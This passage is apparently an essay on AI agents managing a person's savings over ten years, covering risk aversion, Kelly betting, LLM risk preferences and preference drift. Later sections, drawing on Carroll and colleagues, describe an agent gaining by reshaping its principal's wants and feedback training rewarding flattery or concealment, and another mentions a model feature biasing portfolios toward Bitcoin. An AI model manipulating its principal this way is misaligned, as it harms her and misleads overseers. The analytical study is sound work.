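| 10 | 15% | 8% |

The rule can also be used to work out what level of risk aversion a portfolio suits. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, which hold 30%, 60% and 80% in stocks. On the same assumptions, these suit people whose risk aversion is about 5.1, 2.6 and 1.9. Any portfolio the agent buys therefore implies a level of risk aversion, even if the agent never calculates it.

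Under Merton's rule, the saver should hold the same share in stocks for ten years as for one, provided returns are unpredictable and her risk aversion stays constant. The usual advice to hold more stocks when young depends on other facts about a person, such as how many more years they will earn wages.

### A bet that ruins most of the people who repeat it

An agent that aimed for the highest expected balance could do a lot of damage in ten years. A bet that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% gains 5% on average, so after 100 rounds of betting the whole balance, the mean result is about 131 times the starting amount. The mean is that high only because a few people have extraordinary luck. One win and one loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median result, 50 wins and 50 losses, leaves about 0.5% of the starting amount.

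If the saver put in her £100,000, the median result would be £515. She would still have some money, but for her this is *ruin*, a loss she can't recover from. She couldn't pay her mother's mortgage, and the £515 would have to grow 194-fold to get back to £100,000.

The same bet is attractive if she stakes only part of her money each time:

| Share staked each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of finishing ahead |
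|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 82% |
| 25% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 times | 1.0 times | 46% |
| 100% | 131 times | 0.005 times | 14% |

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) that a gambler should stake the share of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which here is 25%. Over enough rounds, someone who follows Kelly's rule is almost certain to overtake someone who always stakes a different share.

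In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson objected that being almost certain to finish ahead doesn't make Kelly's rule right for everyone. The rule is best for someone whose risk aversion is exactly 1. A saver whose risk aversion is 5 should stake only about 5%, because she cares more about the unlucky runs. If she wins just 40 of the 100 rounds, Kelly's rule leaves her with 20% of her money and the smaller stake leaves her with 80%. The chance that she wins 40 or fewer is about 3%. In the stock market example, Kelly's rule would have her put 154% of her savings in stocks, so she would have to borrow £54,000.

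The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists average the wrong thing. The figure of 131 is an average over many people who each play once through, but the saver has only one life, so what matters to her is the average over time. Physicists call a quantity *ergodic* if the two averages agree, and wealth in this bet isn't ergodic. Peters and Adamou's *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) derives the right attitude to risk from how wealth grows. Someone who repeatedly stakes a share of her wealth should act as Kelly recommended, and someone who makes bets of a fixed size should maximize her average gain. If this were correct, the agent could work out how much risk to take without learning anything about the saver's feelings.

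Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020) that expected utility theory never assumed the two averages were equal. The theory applies to one person's choice, even one she will never repeat. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets Peters's advice as maximising the growth rate, and quotes him as saying that gamblers already had the idea.

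The economists have the stronger case. Peters is right that an agent that pursued the highest average outcome would ruin most savers, but anyone with ordinary risk aversion would already refuse to stake everything. His argument doesn't show that a saver is mistaken to want less risk than Kelly's rule allows, so the agent still has to find out how much risk she wants.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that risk aversion might make less sense once agents make many more decisions for people. Their example is a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred, which have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. More tosses lower the chance of a loss here because the size of the bet is fixed. An agent that stakes a large share of the fund on each trade is more likely to ruin it the more it trades.

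### Money now and money later

The agent also has to assume how patient the saver is. To someone who discounts the future at 1% a year, £100,000 in ten years is worth 100,000 ÷ 1.01¹⁰, or about £90,500, today. At 7% it is worth about £50,800. If she asks whether to spend £70,000 on an extension now or leave it to grow to £100,000 over those ten years, the agent can't answer without assuming a discount rate.

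*AI Financial Advice* (2026) finds that language models' advice broadly fits economists' theory of saving over a lifetime but implies unusually high patience. An agent that gave such advice would tend to tell the person it acts for to put off spending. The models also let portfolios drift as prices change. If a fund has 60% in stocks and is left alone while stocks double, the share in stocks rises to 75%. The risk aversion implied by that share falls from 2.6 to 2.1, even though nobody decided to change it.

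A single discount rate may not describe her preferences. Many people show *present bias*, an extra preference for having things immediately. Suppose she counts everything later than today at 70% of its value and otherwise doesn't discount. She prefers £1,000 today to £1,200 in a year, because the £1,200 feels like £840. But she also prefers £1,200 in ten years to £1,000 in nine, because they feel like £840 and £700. In nine years, when the £1,000 is available immediately, she will change her mind and ask for it.

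Robert Strotz examined this problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A person who foresees that her preferences will change can bind her later self, or she can choose the best plan that her later self will actually follow. An agent could lock the money away until year ten, or it could assume that she will withdraw it in year nine and avoid investments with an exit fee. It could also do whatever she asks at the time. More data about her won't settle which to do, because the earlier and later preferences are both hers and they conflict. A reasonable compromise is for her to agree at the start to give a month's notice for withdrawals, except in emergencies, so that she has to decide before she can reach the money.

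Patience and risk aversion can also get mixed up. In the standard model, one number measures both how much she dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven spending over the years. If savings safely earn 3% after inflation and she discounts at 1%, her spending should grow each year by

(3% − 1%) ÷ risk aversion

With a risk aversion of 2, her yearly spending rises by about 10% over the decade, and with 10, by only 2%. So an agent that learns she dreads a crash will also conclude that she wants to spend almost the same amount every year. But she might be happy to live cheaply now and travel later, provided the money is safe.

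Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin (1989) separated the two with the formula

U = [(1 − b)c¹⁻ᵏ + bM¹⁻ᵏ]^(1/(1−k))

Here c is this year's spending, b is her patience and k is her dislike of uneven spending. M is the guaranteed future she would accept in exchange for her uncertain one. Risk aversion affects only M, so the agent can change its estimate of her risk aversion without changing its estimate of k. It then has to learn three numbers (b, k and her risk aversion) instead of two.

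### Asking people how much risk they want

A standard way to measure risk aversion is to give people a list of choices between two lotteries. In a version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100% down the list. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. Between 56% and 81% of participants chose the safer lottery more than four times.

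Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that such hypothetical choices don't predict real ones well, and that different methods give inconsistent results for the same person. They have more confidence in records of real behaviour and in people's general descriptions of themselves. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2011) also found support for self-descriptions in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, where one question about willingness to take risks "in general" was the best all-round predictor of whether people held stocks, smoked or chose risky jobs, though it left most of the differences between people unexplained.

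Real behaviour can be ambiguous too. If the saver has always kept 31% of her money in stocks, she could have a risk aversion of 5 and expect an excess return of 5%, or have a risk aversion of 3 and expect 3%. The agent would have to ask what return she expected before it could infer her risk aversion.

An agent also has to decide how often to ask the client about her attitude to risk. Robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, usually start with an online questionnaire. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models one that asks again at regular intervals. The client's true risk aversion changes with her age, the economy and events in her own life. The adviser can see the first two, but learns about her life only by asking. But her answers are biased, because she feels bolder after the market has done well and more timid after it has done badly.

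If the adviser rarely consults the client, its information goes out of date, but if it consults her often, her mood affects its information more. It should ask constantly if she has no bias, and only once if nothing in her life ever changes. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, its approximate formula gives an average error of about 18% when the adviser asks every month, 12% every four months and 18% once a year. Real firms also discourage constant changes. Wealthfront, for example, let clients change their risk score only once a month.

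This complicates the case for local preferences and consultation, because consulting the principal more often can make the agent's picture of her less accurate, even if she answers honestly. The figures depend on how strongly recent returns affect her, which the agent would have to estimate.

Capponi and colleagues also ask whether the adviser should ever resist the client. In their simulations, a fund that keeps 60% in stocks for ten years gains 88% on average, compared with 74% for a fund that starts with the same share but cuts it by three tenths in every recession, as many clients want. However, keeping the share constant is riskier, and the simulations assume that recessions are a good time to own stocks. They recommend encouraging clients to keep the share constant, which seems right if a client's fear is temporary. But a client who has just lost her job may be right to want less risk.

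### The model's own attitude to risk

When the saver hasn't said how much risk she wants, the language model may apply its own risk preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios described only by their expected return and volatility. All twelve were risk averse, but their estimated risk aversion differed by a factor of nearly four. The estimates imply that GPT-4o would lean towards a portfolio with a 6% return and 10% volatility over one with an 11% return and 30% volatility, while GPT-4o mini would lean towards the second, although OpenAI made both models.

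The term "risk averse" can also be misleading. The estimates run from about 0.6 to 2.3 when converted roughly to the scale in Merton's rule, and even the most cautious of these models would put more than half of the saver's fund in stocks. The strength of models' preference between two portfolios also changed when a third was added that was plainly worse than one of them. That addition shouldn't affect a consistent investor's preference.

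Other tests give a different impression of how cautious models are. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing on lottery-style choices from transport surveys, and both models were more risk averse than the people. Models' order from bold to cautious may be more stable than their exact level of caution. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing. Five of the models kept the same order across all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also varied less than the people did, so a saver with an unusual attitude to risk might not find any model that shares it by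 default.

Instructions can greatly change a model's attitude to risk. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave Schwab's questionnaire to three older models 100 times each. The models scored about 10 for risk tolerance when told to answer as a risk-averse person, and 34 to 39 when told to answer as a risk-seeking one. The same instruction also changed their answers about time. GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer horizon than the risk-averse one, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave her a much shorter one. The instructions included nothing about her horizon, so an agent that knows only a saver's attitude to risk may also guess her horizon.

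Developers can also train an attitude to risk into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to show two different levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched them. Training could also serve someone else's interests. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, found that strengthening one internal feature of a model raised Bitcoin's share of its portfolios by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing it lowered the share by 4.6 points. A saver would struggle to notice a shift of that size.

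Human advisers are a poor standard of comparison. *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster et al., 2017) found that Canadian advisers put clients with different risk preferences into similar portfolios, and that an adviser's own portfolio predicted the clients' portfolios well. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf et al.) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and judged their advice generally suitable.

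An agent can provide some of the benefit without knowing the client's attitude to risk. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose investment platform introduced an AI assistant. Those who used it shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks to index funds. This reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified. Investors are better off without risks that earn them nothing, however cautious they are, so an agent can safely recommend this shift to a stranger.

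### Matching the saver or choosing a default

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Clatterbuck and colleagues for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two ways to design an agent that takes risks for someone. A *proxy agent* copies the user's attitude to risk. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or limits that attitude, and users choose the tool for its results, much as they choose a pension fund.

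The choice between them depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose an adviser secretly bets a cautious client's whole pension and wins. If caution is only her strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing she values. But if she minds having her money at risk, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer, and this view favours a proxy.

A developer could compromise between the two designs by copying the user's attitude except where it is reckless, starting from a default that adjusts to her, or offering a menu of agents with fixed attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that sorting people into a few ready-made classes may work better than copying each person's attitude, because measurements of individual attitudes are so rough. This seems sensible for savings, since a saver can look at the worst past loss of each portfolio and pick one without knowing her own risk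 aversion.

If she doesn't pick, the agent needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a driver whose seatbelts are broken should ask the passengers before setting off, but doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people, by depriving them of gains they would have taken a risk to get.

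Merton's model supports part of each argument. An error in the share of stocks costs the saver the equivalent of a sure yearly loss of

½ × risk aversion × variance × error²

If a saver's risk aversion is 5 and the agent assumes 2, it puts 77% of her money in stocks instead of 31%, and on £100,000 the error costs her about £1,740 a year. Assuming 5 for a saver whose risk aversion is 2 costs about £690 a year. If the two kinds of saver are equally common, the default with the lowest average cost is 44% in stocks. This is below the midpoint of 54% because the first error costs more, but well above the 31% that Buchak's principle would give.

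### How much a few numbers can settle

An agent that can only move money between funds needs to know little about a person's values. Her risk aversion, her patience, the dates on which she needs money and a list of forbidden investments would settle most of its decisions. This is a good case for the view that local preferences are enough, although some of those numbers depend on the rest of her life.

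Suppose her future wages are as safe as bonds and worth another £100,000 today. Her total wealth is then £200,000, and with a risk aversion of 5 she should have about £61,700 in stocks, or 62% of the fund. If she becomes too ill to work, the right amount falls to £30,900. Her attitude to risk hasn't changed, but an agent that doesn't know about her illness will leave twice the right amount in stocks.

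A housing plan has a similar effect. If she must have £60,000 for a house in four years, the agent can put that in safe bonds and apply Merton's rule to the other £40,000. With a risk aversion of 2, she would hold £30,900 in stocks. Someone with the same total savings, a risk aversion of 5 and no housing plan would hold the same amount. The agent can't tell the two apart from their portfolios, but if stocks halve, the first should buy about £3,500 more in stocks and the second about £10,700 more.

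Language models may not look for such facts. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), the portfolios they recommend depend mostly on a client's reported risk tolerance and little on her age, income, timeline or need for ready cash. Financial rules require advisers to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and her capacity to bear losses, but a questionnaire about her feelings measures only her willingness.

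If her brother asks to borrow £20,000 from the fund, the agent can calculate how the loan would affect her retirement, but it can't infer from her risk aversion how much she would give up to help him. It should ask her, just as someone with power of attorney needs express permission to make a gift.

Events like these are better reasons for a check-in than a market crash. Capponi and colleagues expect that a client who gets in touch because of the market will usually do so after extreme returns, when her answers are most biased. But an agent with access only to her investments won't see a diagnosis or a new baby, and letting it read her email would greatly increase its breadth. It could instead ask her twice a year whether anything has changed in her health, work, family or housing, before it asks how she feels about risk.

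## When the principal's preferences change during the delegation

A saver's wishes can change while her health, work and family stay the same, so an agent that asks only about events in her life may miss the change. Suppose a saver tells her agent at 35 that she wants to stop work at 55. By 41 she has £100,000, and the agent has put £80,000 of it in an account that pays a bonus if she leaves the money there until 55 and charges 25% on earlier withdrawals. Then she asks for £50,000 to start a company. Only £20,000 is in ordinary savings, so to get the other £30,000 she would have to withdraw £40,000 from the locked account and pay a £10,000 charge.

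She may be asking because she has lost her job and needs an income. In that case her circumstances have changed but her preferences haven't, and the agent can work out a new plan from what it already knows about her. Or she may have learned that firms like the one she has in mind often sell for enough to retire on, which could make the company a better route to her old goal. In both cases she would probably have made the same request at 35 if she had been in the same position or known the same facts. The agent can ask her whether she would have.

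If the answer is no, her preferences may have changed, which is called *preference drift*. Perhaps she would now rather spend twenty years building something than stop work early. If so, her old instruction is out of date and the agent needs a new one. But the agent may have caused the change. If its weekly summaries led with stories about successful founders because she always opened those, six years of reading them may explain much of her new ambition.

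The agent's goals can also drift while the principal's stay the same. Software that summarises a long session can drop an instruction, and a new version of the model may take more risk than the old one. She can check for this by giving the agent the same sample decisions every year. If its choices have changed and she still wants what she wanted before, the agent needs correcting.

### How much people change in ten years

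People seem to change more than they expect. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all through the website of a French television show. Some predicted how their personality, values or tastes would change over the next ten years, and others reported how they had changed over the last ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life.

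In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said what they would pay now to see their favourite band in ten years. Others said what they would pay to see a concert in the coming week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. The first group's average was $129 and the second's was $80. A saver who similarly overestimates how long her preferences will last will lock away too much money for a goal she has now.

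Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the method because the researchers hadn't followed anyone for ten years to see how much they really changed. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone whose extraversion is equally likely to rise or fall by two points should predict no change, even though she is certain to change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people only how much they would change "as a person", and found the same gap. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people looking back knew whether the band's later albums were any good.

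Later studies did follow the same people, though they measured life satisfaction, which isn't a preference. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used a survey in which 2,390 American adults rated their lives three times, about nine years apart. About 36% of them had expected too little change, 26% too much, and 38% had been about right. Average satisfaction hardly moved. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that an average can stay stable while individuals change. They reanalysed the survey person by person and found that people had underestimated how much they would change, though the gap was small.

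*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) came closer to testing the original claim by measuring the personality and values of 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Both groups changed more than they had predicted, and they were worst at predicting changes they would dislike. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had expected them to rise. Some of this apparent change is noise, because people rarely give identical answers to the same questionnaire twice. The illusion is probably real but smaller than the early results suggested.

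Noise also matters in judging which preferences last. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and asked how important they found values such as security, achievement and helping others. A correlation of 1 between two surveys would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 after twelve years. If most of the drop from 1 to 0.53 is noise, the values themselves were fairly steady.

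The youngest generation changed most, coming to care more about security and less about excitement. An agent that relied on averages would therefore not have predicted that this saver would want to start a company. The values a person considers most important are also much more stable than the rest, according to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*.

Attitudes to risk are less dependable. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, covering 579,114 people. They estimated that real differences between people, rather than random error, accounted for about 61% of the variation in scores when people described their own willingness to take risks, but only 25% when they chose between gambles or did similar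 tasks. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age, but they too became a less reliable guide as time passed.

According to DocCheck, Anika Josef and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers that 44,076 people in Germany gave between 2004 and 2014. Willingness to take risks changed most in young adulthood and old age. The Max Planck Society's *Risk-taking propensity changes, especially in young adulthood and in older age* adds that the changes were particularly large for work and recreation. A questionnaire the saver filled in at 35 is therefore weak evidence of how she feels at 41 about giving up a salary.

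Medical choices can change within weeks. An *advance directive* records which treatments someone would want if they could no longer say so, and it is useful only if those wishes last. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. The share who had changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked.

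Part of that rise is unavoidable, since someone who answers seven times has more chances to change their answer than someone who answers twice. Some changes are also temporary. The review mentions a study in which terminally ill patients reported their will to live every twelve hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood. In another study, patients reported their goals only twice in six years, and fewer than a quarter had changed them.

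*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that their general aims were more stable than their wish to live longer. The importance they gave to being comfortable was stable for 86% of them, compared with 61% for extending life.

An agent with a ten-year mandate can therefore rely most on the few values its principal cares about most, especially if she is middle-aged. It can rely somewhat on her general description of how much risk she likes. It should expect her work plans, tastes and views on particular treatments to go out of date well before the ten years end.

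### Which of her preferences should count

Even an agent that knew exactly how the saver had changed would have to decide whether to follow her old preferences or her new ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates, but he is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

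Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel that the older man could not release her from a promise she made to the younger one. An agent that refused to hand over the saver's money would be treating the saver the same way, but with much less justification, because she told it to save for early retirement and never told it to ignore her if she changed her mind.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why asking the saver to think harder at 35 might not have helped. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a first child can't work out how good it would be for her, because she doesn't know what it is like or what she will care about afterwards. Starting a company may be like this for some people. Paul suggests that people can choose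 such experiences in order to find out who they will become. An agent can describe the hours and the odds of bankruptcy, but it can't tell the saver whether she wants to find out who she would become.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should weigh up the values they have had, have now and will have. In the simplest form, the score of a choice is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

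where the three Us score it by her past, present and future values, and the weights sum to 1. Past values can deserve some weight because an earlier self may have made sacrifices for them. For six years the saver went without holidays so that she could retire early, and that gives her old plan some claim on the money.

Suppose the agent considers only her past and present values. Paying for the company scores 30 by her values at 35 and 90 by her values at 41, while keeping the money locked away scores 80 and 20. Paying scores higher overall if her present values get more than about 42% of the weight. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights, so the agent would have to learn them from her, as it learns her exchange rates. But she would choose them at 41, with the values she has now. Her future values are even harder to include, because they partly depend on the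 decision. If she runs a company for fourteen years, she may well come to value having done so.

### Why simple rules go wrong

Some of these problems get worse when a developer turns the choice of self into an objective for an AI system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the standard mathematical model of decisions over time. In the standard model, the agent's action changes the situation, and one fixed reward function scores the result. In theirs, the action can also change the person's state of mind, written θ, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The agent maximises

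U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where s is the situation at time t, a is the agent's action and θ is the state of mind that does the scoring. A developer can use θ from the start of the delegation, from each moment as it happens, or from the end. If no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the mathematics can't say which to use.

The saver's case shows what each choice rewards. Suppose she would rate each of the next ten years at 6 if the agent left her wants alone. If it instead spent the first year persuading her to want things that are easy to provide, such as a steadily rising balance, she would rate that year 2 and every later year 8. All ten years would rate a 2 by her original values and an 8 by her new ones.

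| Whose ratings the agent maximises | Leaves her wants alone | Changes her wants |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 60 | 20 |
| Her current ones, year by year | 60 | 74 |
| Her final ones | 60 | 80 |

*Total rating over ten years in the example.*

An agent that obeys her current preferences gains by changing them. This doesn't require malice, because her preferences are among the things its actions affect. With these numbers, the persuasion is worthwhile only if the agent plans more than three years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the agent can permanently change one set of preferences into another. If the person's average ratings after the change would be higher than under any plan that left her preferences alone, changing them is always best over a long enough horizon.

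Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every such incentive. A website that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait, which gets the click but loses the reader's trust later.

Obeying the principal's final preferences is worse, because the agent then ignores the objections she had at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. This can reward the model for flattering them or hiding information.

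Following her initial preferences avoids the problem in the table but creates others. The agent would keep the £80,000 locked away and would have a reason to talk her out of the company. The rule can also reward an agent for influencing the person it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is.

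They tried five more objectives, and each either rewarded unwanted influence or was too cautious. One cautious objective allows a plan only if every version of the person would do at least as well with the agent as without it. For the saver, this would permit an ordinary fund that she can sell at any time, but rule out the locked account if the charge came to more than the account had earned her. In many of their examples, though, this rule prevents the agent from acting.

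These are toy examples in which the agent is assumed to know all the person's possible reward functions, which no real agent does. The paper also points out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. But an agent on a ten-year mandate has far more opportunities to shape someone's wishes than a friend who visits once a month.

### Whether agents notice a change

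An agent first has to notice that a preference is out of date. *P-ContextBench* (2026) reports that leading models had trouble with this on *PersonaMem*, a 2025 benchmark built on simulated conversations, even when the user had stated the preferences openly. A second version of *PersonaMem* revealed preferences only indirectly, over up to ten conversations, and the best models still had limited success.

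Newer tests are closer to what a delegated agent would face. *BeliefShift* (2026) argues that most memory tests treat anything a user says as permanently true, and so reward an agent for repeating an opinion the user has since dropped. *PERMA* (2026) requires agents to piece together preferences from events spread over many sessions and mixed with irrelevant and confusing material. In the personal-preference part of *EvoArena* (2026), users show how they have changed through their choices and repeated requests, and the agent must apply what it has learned to a new kind of decision. *AcCoRD* (2026) changes what the user wants during a task, so the agent must keep asking questions while it works.

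An agent can notice that a person's preferences have changed without knowing what kind of change it is. The saver's request for £50,000 would look the same in the agent's records whether she had lost her job, become enthusiastic about an idea, or been swayed by reading too many of the agent's summaries.

### Keeping an instruction up to date

Some simple arrangements reduce the damage without settling whether her earlier or later preferences should take priority. The most obvious is *scheduled renewal*, in which the agent asks her every year or two whether she still wants what she asked for. The agent only needs to know which instructions to renew and roughly how fast each kind goes out of date. Plans for work might need renewing every year, but her refusal to own tobacco shares could wait longer.

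How the agent asks matters more. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request they see, so people would probably click a button marked "continue as before" just as readily. The agent should ask her what she wants the money for before it shows her what she said last time. Renewal also doesn't protect her from an agent that has influenced her preferences, since she may sincerely confirm the new ones. Someone else, such as an accountant or an agent from another company, should therefore ask her now and then, and she should keep a note of her original reasons where the first agent can't edit it.

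An *expiry date* ends the agent's authority unless the principal renews it, which protects a principal who has forgotten about the arrangement. The agent doesn't need to know her preferences to stop, but it does need to know how to stop safely. Selling everything on the expiry date could mean a large tax bill, so the agent might instead keep paying her standing bills and make no new investments. Expiry is a poor fit for authority meant for emergencies, because a power of attorney could lapse while the person who granted it is unconscious and most needs it.

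A *waiting period* separates moods from lasting changes. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, distinguishes slow changes over a lifetime from the effects of shocks such as an economic crisis, and from the temporary effects of stress or emotion. If the saver still wants the company after two months, stress and present bias are less likely explanations. The agent has to know what she would lose by waiting. A two-month delay may not harm a business plan, but it may ruin the plan if she would lose the lease on her premises. Waiting also does not counter an influence that has built up over six years.

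*Keeping options open* would have helped her most. The agent could have left £50,000 in ordinary savings instead of £20,000. Suppose that locking away the extra £30,000 would gain her £5,000 if she kept to her plan, and would cost her the £10,000 charge if she didn't. If p is the chance that she changes her mind, locking it away is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 5,000 > p × 10,000

which means when p is below one third. If she puts the chance at 10%, the agent should lock the money away, for an average gain of £3,500. If the chance is really 50%, she loses £2,500 on average. Her own estimate is likely to be too low if the research on predicted change is right, so the agent should also look at how often people of her age and in her position change such plans. It needs that figure and the size of the charge, but not what she will want instead.

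Similarly, Murali and colleagues recommend that doctors spend less effort recording patients' decisions in advance and more preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes. That doesn't help a patient who is alone and unconscious, for whom an old document may still be the best evidence of her wishes.

The saver can decide for herself. Her agent should tell her about the £10,000 charge, remind her why she wanted to retire early, and ask whether she could start with the £20,000. If she still wants the rest after the waiting period, the agent should pay it. Someone who, like the nobleman, wants her later requests refused can ask for that in advance. But she should say which requests she means, set a date when the refusal ends, and name a person who can overrule it.
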